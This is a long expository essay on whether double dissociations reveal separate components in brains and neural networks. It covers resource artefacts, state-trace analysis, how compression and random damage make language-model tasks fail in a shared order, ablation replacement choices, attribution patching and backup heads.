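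When the artefacts disappeared, only one dissociation remained, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria attributes this to learning. When a network learns to read aloud, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" has little effect. Regular words therefore reinforce one another and end up well past the threshold for a correct answer. As damage accumulates, the totals drift towards zero, and the words that started furthest past the threshold are generally the last to fail. Frequent words have a similar advantage because the network practises them more often.

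If this explanation is right, making the irregular words more frequent could reverse the result. Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, repeated Bullinaria and Chater's simulations with frequencies taken from the English past tense, where irregular verbs such as "go" are often very common. Even with 600 hidden units, damage occasionally spared the irregular items more than the regular ones. The one-page paper gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how large these dissociations were.

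Bullinaria later got a similar result himself. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones. Suitable amounts of two kinds of damage could then produce a double dissociation, with one damaged network better on regular items and the other better on irregular ones. He considered this a special case because it requires a careful balance between frequency and regularity. But he thought real languages might have this balance, because irregular words tend to become regular or die out unless people use them often.

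Given these results, Bullinaria and Chater can still make a narrower claim, that random damage to a large network yields only single dissociations if the two kinds of item are otherwise matched. This is plausible but helps little in interpreting patients, because Bullinaria himself thinks it would be virtually impossible to match natural tasks such as language on everything that matters. Some opposite deficits are also unrelated to a network's size. McClelland and Lupyan trained one network with 80 per cent of its connections missing, and it got 75 per cent of regular past tenses right but only 22 per cent of exceptions. They trained another that usually failed to register the regular ending, as a child with poor hearing for faint sounds might, and it got 38 per cent of regular verbs and 97 per cent of exceptions right. The second network's deficit came from its input, and extra hidden units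 would not have supplied the missing endings.

A large network might also contain separate components that random damage would almost never reveal. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 serve only long multiplication, another 100 serve only long division, and the rest serve both. Removing five units at random leaves the division units untouched about 24 per cent of the time, but removing 40 does so less than once in 100,000 attempts. The absence of double dissociations after random damage is therefore weak evidence that a network has no separate components. Brain injuries are more likely to be selective if neurons that do the same job lie close together, because a stroke or a wound damages neighbouring tissue.

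### A network without hidden units

In 2024, Malharin and colleagues revisited Plaut's result with a simpler network. They removed the hidden units, which left fewer places for a division of labour to develop. Letter units connected directly to 113 features of meaning, and every feature connected to every other. The network learned 80 words, 60 concrete and 20 abstract.

They trained ten networks from different random starting weights, stopping when the networks were about equally accurate on each kind of word. They then made ten copies of each network, giving 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. In one set of simulations they damaged the connections from letters to features, and in another the connections among the features. They scored each patient by the distance between the pattern of features it produced and the correct pattern.

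Damage to the letter connections usually harmed abstract words more. But at every level of damage, some patients did worse on concrete words, so damage to the same connections could produce either deficit. After damage to the connections among features, every patient did worse on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues tentatively suggest that concrete words share many features, and that the network came to rely on these connections to distinguish their meanings. If so, the network had developed a partial specialisation that nobody designed.

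The first result supports Plaut, because damage to one set of connections produced opposite deficits in a network with very little structure. It is much weaker evidence against Bullinaria and Chater. Malharin and colleagues did not vary the size of their network, and its design suggests that a few connections may have mattered a great deal. The network has one letter unit for each letter that can occur in each position, so a four-letter word activates only four of them. Each feature therefore receives its direct signal from the letters through at most four active connections, and losing one could change the total considerably. It can receive signals from many more of the other features. The double dissociation appeared after damage to the connections from letters to features, where each word relied on few connections, but not after damage to those among features, where it could rely on many.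 This is roughly what Bullinaria and Chater would predict. Malharin and colleagues also found that the patients varied less after damage to the connections among features.

The scoring may also make some losses look worse for concrete words. If damage silenced every feature, a word that should have 18 active features would be about 4.2 units from its correct pattern, while a word that should have five would be only about 2.2 units away. The scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because damage to the letter connections usually had the opposite effect.

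Most importantly, these were relative deficits. Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation when some simulated patients were further from the correct patterns on abstract words and others on concrete words, even though damage had impaired both. They did not require performance on either kind of word to remain normal, or set a minimum size for the difference. They reply that researchers routinely treat disproportionate impairments in patients as evidence of selective ones. Their simulation is a good reason to be more cautious about such cases, but it has much less bearing on a classical double dissociation such as the one between H.M. and K.F.

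## Could one shared weakness explain the pattern?

Damage might weaken a resource that every task needs, such as attention or working memory, and some tasks might need more of it than others. The damage could then impair one task more than another even though both use exactly the same components. This difference is called a resource artefact, where a resource is anything a system can have more or less of.

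### How one shortage can look like two deficits

Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with performance/capacity curves, which plot performance on a task against how much of a resource a person has left. For one task the curve is a straight line, so losing a quarter of the resource lowers performance by a quarter. For another it is S-shaped, so people can lose up to 30 per cent of the resource with almost no effect before performance drops steeply.

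A mildly impaired patient with 75 per cent of the resource left would do better on the S-shaped task than on the straight-line task, while a severely impaired patient with 30 per cent left would do better on the straight-line task. This looks like a double dissociation, although the patients differ only in how much of the same resource they have lost.

Comparing the patients with each other on each task reveals the artefact, because the mildly impaired patient does better on both. If having more of a resource never makes performance worse, whoever has more of it should do at least as well on everything, so one shortage cannot explain a pair of patients who each outperform the other on one task. H.M. and K.F. are such a pair, because H.M. was better at repeating digits and K.F. at learning. Davies warns that a classical double dissociation can still be a resource artefact, but this requires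 a further condition. For example, more of the resource might make one task harder, or the two people might have depended on it differently before their injuries.

### A worked example

A simple formula treats damage as one quantity and gives each task its own fragility:

c = exp(−n h)

Here c is the share of the original ability that remains, h is the amount of damage and n is the task's fragility. With no damage, c is 1. As damage increases, c falls towards 0, quickly if the task is fragile and slowly if it is robust. Suppose a robust task has a fragility of 0.5 and a fragile task has a fragility of 2:

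| Damage (h) | Robust task (n = 0.5) | Fragile task (n = 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.22 |

When h is 1, the system keeps 61 per cent of one ability and only 14 per cent of the other. This is a striking single dissociation, even though only one quantity has changed. The gap is near its largest here, because lighter damage does little harm and heavier damage ruins both tasks. A researcher who adjusts the damage until the contrast looks clearest will end up near this point whether or not the tasks use different components.

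Every row lies on a single curve. The score on the fragile task is the score on the robust task raised to the fourth power, because the fragile task is four times as fragile. The order of the tasks never reverses, because any amount of damage leaves more of the robust ability. Resource curves in general do allow reversals, since an S-shaped curve can cross a straight line.

Suppose a new lesion leaves 0.50 of the robust ability and 0.60 of the fragile one. An h of about 0.26 would leave 0.60 of the fragile ability, but it would also leave 0.88 of the robust one. No value of h fits both scores, so the lesion must have changed something besides h.

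### Reversed association and the state-trace plot

Researchers rarely know the formula that relates damage to performance, so they need a test that works for curves of many shapes. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) recommended looking for a reversed association, which is any relation between performance on two tasks that changes direction (is not monotonic). They preferred this test to dissociations because they argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also argued that the usual inference from dissociations relies on an assumption most psychologists would reject, that each variable influences only the process it is supposed to influence.

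Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* defines a reversed association by two comparisons, one in which the scores on both tasks rise and another in which one score rises while the other falls. The worked example contains both if we add the new lesion. Reducing h from 1 to 0.5 raises both scores. Moving from the new lesion to h = 0.5 raises the robust score from 0.50 to 0.78 but lowers the fragile score from 0.60 to 0.37.

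Two comparisons are required because one process can help one task and hinder another. A more cautious test-taker may be more accurate but slower, so accuracy and speed will move in opposite directions whenever caution changes. As long as caution's effect on each never changes direction, caution alone would not make them move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Kadlec and van Rooij note that if researchers can assume the process helps both tasks, a single comparison in which one score rises and the other falls is enough to reject a one-process explanation. This assumption usually seems fair for damage, though a few random lesions improved performance in Juola and Plunkett's network.

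A state-trace plot makes such reversals visible. Each point represents one condition, such as a particular lesion, with the score on one task on the horizontal axis and the score on the other on the vertical axis. If one quantity explains all the results, and its effect on each task never changes direction, the points will lie on a curve that only rises or only falls.

Real scores are noisy, so some points will stray from the curve even if one shared weakness explains the pattern. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) allowed for this with a statistical test in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*. The test finds the set of scores that is closest to the real scores while keeping all the conditions in the same order on both tasks. It then uses simulations to estimate how often chance would produce a fit that poor.

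One reanalysis covered nine papers on reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories, all cited by other researchers as evidence for two kinds of mental process. In one of the experiments, Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked people to judge whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. Psychologists had interpreted this as fast, intuitive thinking taking over from slow, deliberate thinking. But on a state-trace plot, the four types of argument fell very close to a single rising curve, a result that a single underlying sense of how strong an argument is could produce.

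Many of the other effects were also compatible with one underlying quantity. Stephens and colleagues blame the assumption that equal changes in an underlying ability produce equal changes in the score. Scores have limits, so the same improvement might raise a score from 50 to 70 per cent on one task and from 95 to 98 on another. A researcher using an ordinary analysis could then conclude that the improvement mattered more on the first task, when scores on the second were already near the maximum.

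### Varying quantities and separate systems

Donald Bamber, who introduced state-trace analysis in 1979, has since objected to some of its uses. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove that a curve that only rises rules out a double dissociation but not a single one. The large single dissociation in the worked example lies on such a curve. The 28 studies of category learning tested for single dissociations that a two-system theory had predicted, so it is misleading to say that those dissociations disappeared. They may be real, but Stephens and colleagues are still right that such results do not require two underlying quantities, so by themselves they are weak evidence for two systems.

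Ashby and Bamber's more basic objection is that the method counts the quantities that vary, not the systems that produce the behaviour. They imagine firing a cannonball and measuring how high it goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. Two quantities, such as its initial speed and its angle, determine all three results. But three reasonable people could disagree about how many processes are involved:

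- There is one process, because Newton's laws explain the entire flight.
- There are two, because the gunpowder and the weight of the ball determine the speed, while the tilt of the barrel determines the direction.
- There are two, but they are vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

A state-trace plot can establish that two quantities vary, but it cannot settle this disagreement.

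Ashby and Bamber also formally define a system, since the trouble may only be that "process" is vague. In a single-system model, changing any one quantity alters performance on both tasks or on neither. In a multiple-system model, some changes can affect one system without affecting another. They prove that either kind of model can reproduce any plot the other produces, unless the plot contains a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch. Such a stretch would mean that a manipulation changed performance on one task and had no effect on the other. Distinguishing no effect from a tiny one would take a very large number of trials.

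Some of the models in this proof are artificial, and a researcher might reasonably dismiss them. But Ashby and Bamber also show that two established theories of category learning, one with a single system and one with two, can each generate every type of state-trace plot.

Even a single varying quantity can produce a reversed association if performance on one task peaks at an intermediate value. Suppose a person divides attention between the size and the colour of objects. One task depends only on size, and the other depends equally on both. Shifting attention from colour to size improves both scores until attention is evenly split. After that, the first score keeps rising while the second falls.

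Dunn and Kirsner argued that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij found a related gap in this argument. In their counter-example, performance on one task is the sum of two processes, p and q, where q always equals −p², and performance on a second task depends only on p. As p increases, performance on the first task, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. The relation between the two tasks therefore changes direction, although p completely determines q.

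Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, showed a similar problem using a simple recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier activity back in with each new input. They changed only the network's learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights, and the state-trace plots had more than one curve. Researchers often take this pattern as evidence of two systems, but it can come from varying one setting of a single network. A simpler, single-layer network produced only one curve.

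With two tasks, researchers can tell whether one quantity varies or several do, but they cannot tell two from three. Ashby and Bamber show that adding a third task lets them make that distinction. Researchers can easily give a language model many tasks, but even if they found more varying quantities, they still would not know how many components the model has.

### Seven kinds of damage in eight language models

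In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (November 2026) fitted the formula from the worked example to damaged language models. They used eight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They registered their main predictions before running the tests.

They damaged each model in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods, which developers use to make models cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT delete the weights that seem to matter least, while GPTQ stores weights less precisely.

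The models attempted 16 tasks. Some were simple, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word or finding a code in the prompt. Others came from published tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. Wang and Bagci scored each task by how much of the original performance above chance survived:

retained score = (accuracy after damage − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

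For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 85 to 55 per cent on a four-option test, its retained score is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.5.

Within one model and one kind of damage, the formula accounted for between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation. Different kinds of damage also made the tasks fail in much the same order. The median correlation between task fragilities was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage, and 0.875 for compression and random damage in the same model. A few extreme tasks did not produce this agreement on their own. When Wang and Bagci left out the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation with compression was still 0.73, whereas shuffling the task names rarely gave more than 0.18.

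They also fitted a statistical model that gave each task in each answer format a single fragility across all seven kinds of damage. This explained 72 to 82 per cent of the variation, compared with 84 to 91 per cent when each kind of damage had its own set of fragilities. A single fragility therefore accounts for most of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

The result shows that we should expect large differences between tasks even when the damage has no particular target. We can't conclude from the shared order that the tasks share components, because random damage is likely to weaken every component at once.

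### Why some tasks fail first

Wang and Bagci could use the undamaged models to partly predict the order in which tasks would fail. For each task they measured the answer margin, which is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the most probable wrong answer's probability. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63 per cent of the variation in fragility between tasks.

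The difficulty of the tasks does not fully explain why some fail before others. A model can get most questions right while preferring the right answers by only a small margin. In six of the seven models compared, this margin was a better predictor than the original accuracy. Statistically removing the effect of the margin reduced the agreement between models from 0.95 to 0.68, while removing the effect of accuracy reduced it only to 0.92.

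The explanation they offer is fairly simple. Damage disturbs the probabilities, and an answer survives as long as the disturbance is smaller than its margin. Survival then depends on the ratio of the margin to the typical size of the disturbance. Combining this with the formula c = exp(−n h) gives:

fragility ∝ margin^(−β)

If h grows with the square of the typical disturbance, then β is 2, and a task with twice the margin has a quarter of the fragility. That is the difference between the robust and fragile tasks in the worked example. The median estimate of β was 1.95, but individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the relation is best treated as approximate. Still, it shows that the shared weakness need not be a component or a resource like attention. It may just be that some right answers have a smaller margin over the wrong ones.

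The same seems to be true of individual facts. Among capitals that a model originally knew, those that appeared more often with their countries in a large collection of text tended to survive longer, with a median correlation of 0.42. The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model could read in the prompt rather than recall. A damaged model might still name the capital of France but not that of Burkina Faso, and this would not suggest that it had a separate component for each country.

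Patients with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about words and things, also lose unfamiliar facts before familiar ones. Wang and Bagci say the resemblance is in what disappears and in what order, not in the underlying mechanism.

These results also make broad labels such as "knowledge" risky. Well-known capitals were among the most robust items in every model, but exam questions about history, geography and nutrition were more fragile than the average task. A researcher comparing knowledge with arithmetic could get opposite results depending on which knowledge test they chose.

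### Formats and guessing

Each task came in four formats. The model had to choose between options, write just the answer, put the answer in a short structured format called JSON, or write the answer twice with a comma between. Wang and Bagci found that the format affected fragility a great deal. The last column below applies the formula to their median results for random damage, supposing that 80 per cent of the ability remains when the model only has to choose:

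| Format | Relative fragility, random damage | Relative fragility, compression | Retained score, random damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an option | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Write the answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Write it in JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| Write it twice | 8 | 6.5 | 0.17 |

If a researcher tested arithmetic by having a model write answers twice and history with multiple-choice questions, the model could appear to lose arithmetic and keep history even if both were equally secure.

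Much of the extra loss came from broken templates rather than wrong answers. At intermediate levels of damage, 83 per cent of failed responses in the "write it twice" format broke the template, and 79 per cent of those still contained the correct answer. When a damaged model failed in this format, it could still give the bare answer 69 per cent of the time. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations for why writing an answer twice was even more fragile than JSON, and none accounted for it.

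When the researchers ignored the template and checked only whether the right answer appeared, writing the answer was still about 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it. This part of the result is less secure because it depends on how they treated guessing. When they set the chance of guessing correctly to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust in five of the eight models, but they had predicted at least seven.

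Task format and guessing may also explain many published claims about which abilities a damaged model loses first. Wang and Bagci re-examined 13 published rankings, and in nine of them the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. For example, when Yufeng Du and colleagues gave one model a much longer input, it lost 70 per cent of its score above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 48 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems with written answers. Mathematics had seemed more vulnerable because the model lost 34.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU, but its MMLU score had started only about 29 points above the level of guessing.

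Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that removing a fifth of a model's layers reduced its GSM8K score from 50 to 10.6 per cent but left its MMLU score largely intact. The difference remained when the model also wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, so the tests' different formats do not explain it. But this is only a single dissociation, and one shared weakness could produce it if the mathematical problems are more sensitive to damage.

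### Where the shared order breaks down

The order was least consistent under GPTQ. Within each model, it resembled the order under random damage, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.90. But when Wang and Bagci compared different models under GPTQ, the median correlation was only 0.095. They had predicted at least 0.6, and the median for each of the other two compression methods was above 0.92. The comparison involved only six pairs of models and at most four GPTQ settings per model in the main analysis, so it is hard to know whether GPTQ damages different models in different ways.

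Results were also less predictable for tasks with long answers. Wang and Bagci tested mathematical reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program. In four models, they compared each task's position under random noise with its position under Wanda. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 positions would be reasonably stable, but only 10 were. Mathematical reasoning became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. A single quantity cannot explain that change if each task's fragility is fixed. However, a long answer gives a damaged model many chances to make a mistake that spoils the rest, and different kinds of damage may produce such mistakes at different rates, so the change does not show that reasoning has its own component.

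The most interesting exception may come from a test that the researchers could not complete as planned. To see whether the location of damage mattered, they removed a block of consecutive layers near the end of each model. Only three models still had enough measurable tasks, and the plan required five. In two of these, the order in which tasks failed correlated only 0.53 or 0.54 with the order under noise, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 among the random kinds of damage. In the third, the correlation was essentially zero (−0.04). Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that damage in a particular place can produce a pattern that random damage does not.

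The shared order is therefore most useful as a baseline. Wang and Bagci used fragilities measured under random damage, together with a few results from each compressed model, to predict its accuracy on other tasks. Their predictions were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when they assumed every ability declined equally. They had aimed for an error of 10 points, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 12. Fragilities measured in other model families worked nearly as well.

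Researchers who disable particular heads or neurons could make a similar comparison. In the worked example, random damage that leaves 0.61 of the robust ability also leaves 0.14 of the fragile one, so a targeted ablation with the same two scores would be unremarkable despite the large gap between them. An ablation that left 0.14 of the robust ability and 0.61 of the fragile one would be much better evidence that the targeted parts matter more for the robust ability than for the fragile one.

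### Dissociations that arise by luck

A point can also stray from the curve because of measurement error. To see how often apparent dissociations should occur, Bates and colleagues examined three definitions that researchers use, explicitly or implicitly. They compared the number of cases expected if two tests were completely unrelated with the number among 157 patients in Rome who had named objects and actions:

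| Definition of a dissociation | Expected if unrelated | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Above average on one test and below average on the other | 79 | 20 |
| The same, but at least one standard deviation below average on the weaker test | 40 | 5 |
| At least one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other | 9 | 0 |

If the tests were unrelated, half of all patients would count as dissociated under the loosest definition, so a few such cases are not remarkable in themselves. Far fewer than half of the patients in Rome were dissociated, because those who named objects well usually named actions well too, with a correlation of 0.84.

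A low correlation between two tests may mean that they measure independent abilities, or just that they are unreliable, since random errors in either test pull the correlation towards zero. Bates and colleagues warn that unreliable tests therefore yield many false dissociations. The same applies to language models, especially if a researcher compares two short sets of questions after a single ablation.

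The number of comparisons matters too. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used the activity of six small language models to predict recordings of people's brains while they listened to natural speech. Jia then removed information from the models' activity, such as how surprising each word was or where phrases ended, to see whether particular predictions became worse. The measure of specificity was:

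specificity = drop in the matching prediction − average drop in the other predictions

If removing information about phrases reduced the matching score by 0.04 and the other scores by 0.03 on average, the specificity would be only 0.01. Most of the 0.04 drop would reflect a general loss.

One of 300 tests for a double dissociation passed, but it did not meet the study's full criteria. If 300 independent tests each had a 5 per cent probability of passing by luck, about 15 would pass, so one success would mean very little. The models' activity also had not predicted the recordings better than controls such as random numbers or the same activity shifted in time. Without a convincing prediction, removing information could not show which parts of a successful prediction depended on that information.

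Searches for specialised parts of a language model can involve many more comparisons. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and 16 tasks form 120 pairs, so disabling each head in turn and comparing every pair of tasks would give 17,280 comparisons. If 1 per cent of them looked like dissociations by chance, there would be about 173 false ones, and a researcher could easily find two that pointed in opposite directions. Researchers can guard against this simply by using half of the questions to choose promising heads and the other half to test them. Real differences should remain on the new questions, where most of the chance ones should disappear.

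## How ablating a model differs from a brain lesion

Researchers who ablate a model decide which part to disable, whereas they have no control over which tissue a stroke damages. They also decide what to put in the disabled part's place and which losses to measure. Any of these choices can create a dissociation or hide one.

### Choosing and disabling a part

An ablation experiment starts with an intact model, a set of prompts and a score, such as how much more probable the right answer is than a wrong one. The researcher picks a part of the model, for example one attention head, and overwrites its activity while the model processes a prompt. The later layers then compute with the altered numbers. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the ablated model's score and the intact model's. Some researchers overwrite weights instead of activity.

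Something has to replace the original activity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work that compares ablations with brain lesions, lists the common choices. Besides adding random noise, researchers can use:

- zero ablation, which sets the activity to 0
- mean ablation, which uses the part's average activity over many texts
- resample ablation, which uses the part's activity on a different text. If that text differs from the original only in the respect under study, this is a counterfactual replacement.

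When part of a model is ablated by setting its output to zero, later layers still process the zero as they would any other input, and it may be a value that the part rarely produces. Zeroing is therefore less like cutting out tissue than it may seem.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. The later layers make the model answer "True" if the activity is above 3 and "False" otherwise. The neuron's average activity over equal numbers of true and false statements is 4.

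| Replacement | New activity | Answer to a true statement | Answer to a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | True (right) | False (right) |
| Zero | 0 | False (wrong) | False (right) |
| Mean | 4 | True (right) | True (wrong) |
| Counterfactual | 2 or 6 | False (wrong) | True (wrong) |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look necessary only for true statements, and mean ablation makes it look necessary only for false ones. Together, these results form a double dissociation, even though the researcher disabled the same neuron both times and it has the same function for both kinds of statement.

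Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each statement with a partner of the opposite truth value and find the midpoint between the neuron's activities on the two:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new activity) ÷ (partner's activity − original activity)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. In the example, zero ablation gives a true statement a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) ÷ (2 − 6) = −2, which goes beyond a full swap. It gives a false statement a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal the researcher meant to delete. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 here, but Ahmad and colleagues found that in real models its dose varies from pair to pair. A dissociation that appears under only one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence about the model.

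### Estimating the effects of many ablations

An exact test takes a separate run for every part on every prompt, which is slow for a model with tens of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a counterfactual replacement from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the part's activity changes:

estimated effect = (replacement activity − original activity) × gradient

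*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that one backward pass, which traces influence from the output back through the network, gives this estimate for every part at once. The formula assumes, however, that the score changes along a straight line. Suppose the probability of "True" in the example follows an S-shaped curve and is 95 per cent when the activity is 6 and 27 per cent when it is 2. Swapping 6 for 2 lowers the probability by 68 percentage points. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 4.5 points per unit, so the formula predicts a drop of only 18 points for the 4-unit change.

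*AtP* (2024) describes how attribution patching can misjudge the effect of attention heads that attend so strongly to one token that a small change has almost no effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). Corrections have since improved the method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of the score, which researchers can calculate. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error, so measuring a few effects exactly can greatly reduce it.

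Attribution patching can still fail badly. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects (0.09). The method is a reasonable way to shortlist parts, as long as exact ablations confirm the results, but it may miss a part whose gradient is misleadingly flat.

### Subtractivity and universality

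The argument from double dissociation assumes subtractivity, meaning that damage adds nothing new to the system. A model with frozen weights fits this assumption better in one way than a patient like K.F., who had years to adapt, because the model can't learn a workaround.

An ablated model has no time to recover, which can also mislead researchers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare ablation with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but finches with permanent damage there soon sing again. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate disruption exaggerates how much the region itself contributes to song.

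An ablation can also add something, as zero did in the example. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. Their main experiments set weights to zero, and they repeated some of them using average weights instead. The results were similar, so the choice of zero is unlikely to explain their findings, though this does not rule it out for other studies.

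Universality, the assumption that everyone starts with the same components, holds automatically when researchers lesion copies of one model. They can also test an intact copy on the same questions, which is rarely possible with patients. If the model always picks the most probable token, repeating a lesion should produce the same answer to a given question word for word.

Universality across models needs to be tested. Roll and colleagues damaged models from three families and found very similar proportions of symptoms, with an average similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means identical proportions. This is weaker evidence of universality than it looks, because damage to quite different parts also produced similar symptoms. By their measure of distance, symptom rates after damage to attention and after damage to the layers of neurons differed by only 3.7 percentage points in total. Model size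 also mattered, since damage to any single layer produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights, about seven times as many as in the main experiments.

Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can keep the same algorithm during training while the heads that carry it out change. Two models may therefore do a task the same way but use different heads.

### Compensation by other parts

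Locality, the assumption that undamaged parts go on working as before, is only partly true of a frozen model. After ablation, the remaining heads and neurons keep the same weights, but their outputs may change.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this problem its popular name. It reported that disabling one attention layer led another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so it might be expected to make a model robust to missing parts.

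The best-known example of a model compensating for ablation involves a small circuit in GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

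To find such backups, Gong and colleagues test each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main three are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

On this measure, a true backup outranked another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. There is also a proof that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head until something else fails. So the model may normally use a head even if removing it does no harm.

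Backups, like workarounds in patients, can produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts. Suppose two tasks both use heads A and B, but other heads can replace A only on task I and B only on task II. Removing A then harms only task II, and removing B harms only task I.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, which suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues offer a less dramatic explanation. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found later neurons and similar small units that opposed the answer even before any ablation. Their opposition depended on the strength of the signal from earlier neurons:

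contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For example, a unit with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and so works against the answer. An ablation that reduces the dose to 0 raises the unit's contribution to 1. This makes up three points of the loss, although the unit has not switched on or changed its rule.

Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at intermediate doses reasonably well. Seven of ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit followed the same rule. The main evidence comes from one task and one token of output, so it is too early to conclude that all self-repair works this way.

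Compensation can also grow as more parts are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. The measured loss from an ablation is therefore the part's own contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensates for. Compensation also varies between inputs, so performance on two tasks can fall by different amounts even if the part contributes equally to both.

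### Lesions of a microprocessor

Parts that serve several functions cause a different problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console, disabled one transistor at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would each still start.

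Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still ran. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, which could suggest that the chip has a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading" because each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding, that many programs could use. A transistor that matters for only one of these three games might matter for a dozen others.

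In this example, a double dissociation still supports a modest conclusion. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, each game needs something that the other can do without. But it would be a mistake to call the first one the Donkey Kong transistor. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticizes many studies of AI models for stopping at the first. A researcher who thinks a transistor helps with addition should predict which other programs will fail without it, then run them to check.

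Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replied that part of the problem is damaging one thing at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders and found that removing one particular neuron hardly affected the network's score, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. The connection restrained the neuron's activity, so presumably the neuron did more harm when left unrestrained than when removed.

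They recommend damaging many combinations of parts and averaging the difference each part makes. This average is called the Shapley value. Suppose a network scores 100 if it has either of two neurons and 0 if it has neither. Removing one neuron at a time suggests that both are useless. But if researchers start with neither and restore them in turn, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each neuron adds 50. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant in the game-playing network was the most important.

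Ablating heads in many different combinations is a good way to handle backups, but it takes a lot of computation. GPT-2's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ possible combinations, so researchers can only test a sample. Many of the ablated models are also so badly damaged that they may reveal little about the intact one. Even a better measure of how much a component matters to a task would not show what the component does. For example, measuring how much a transistor matters to running the game Donkey Kong would not show that the transistor helps with addition.

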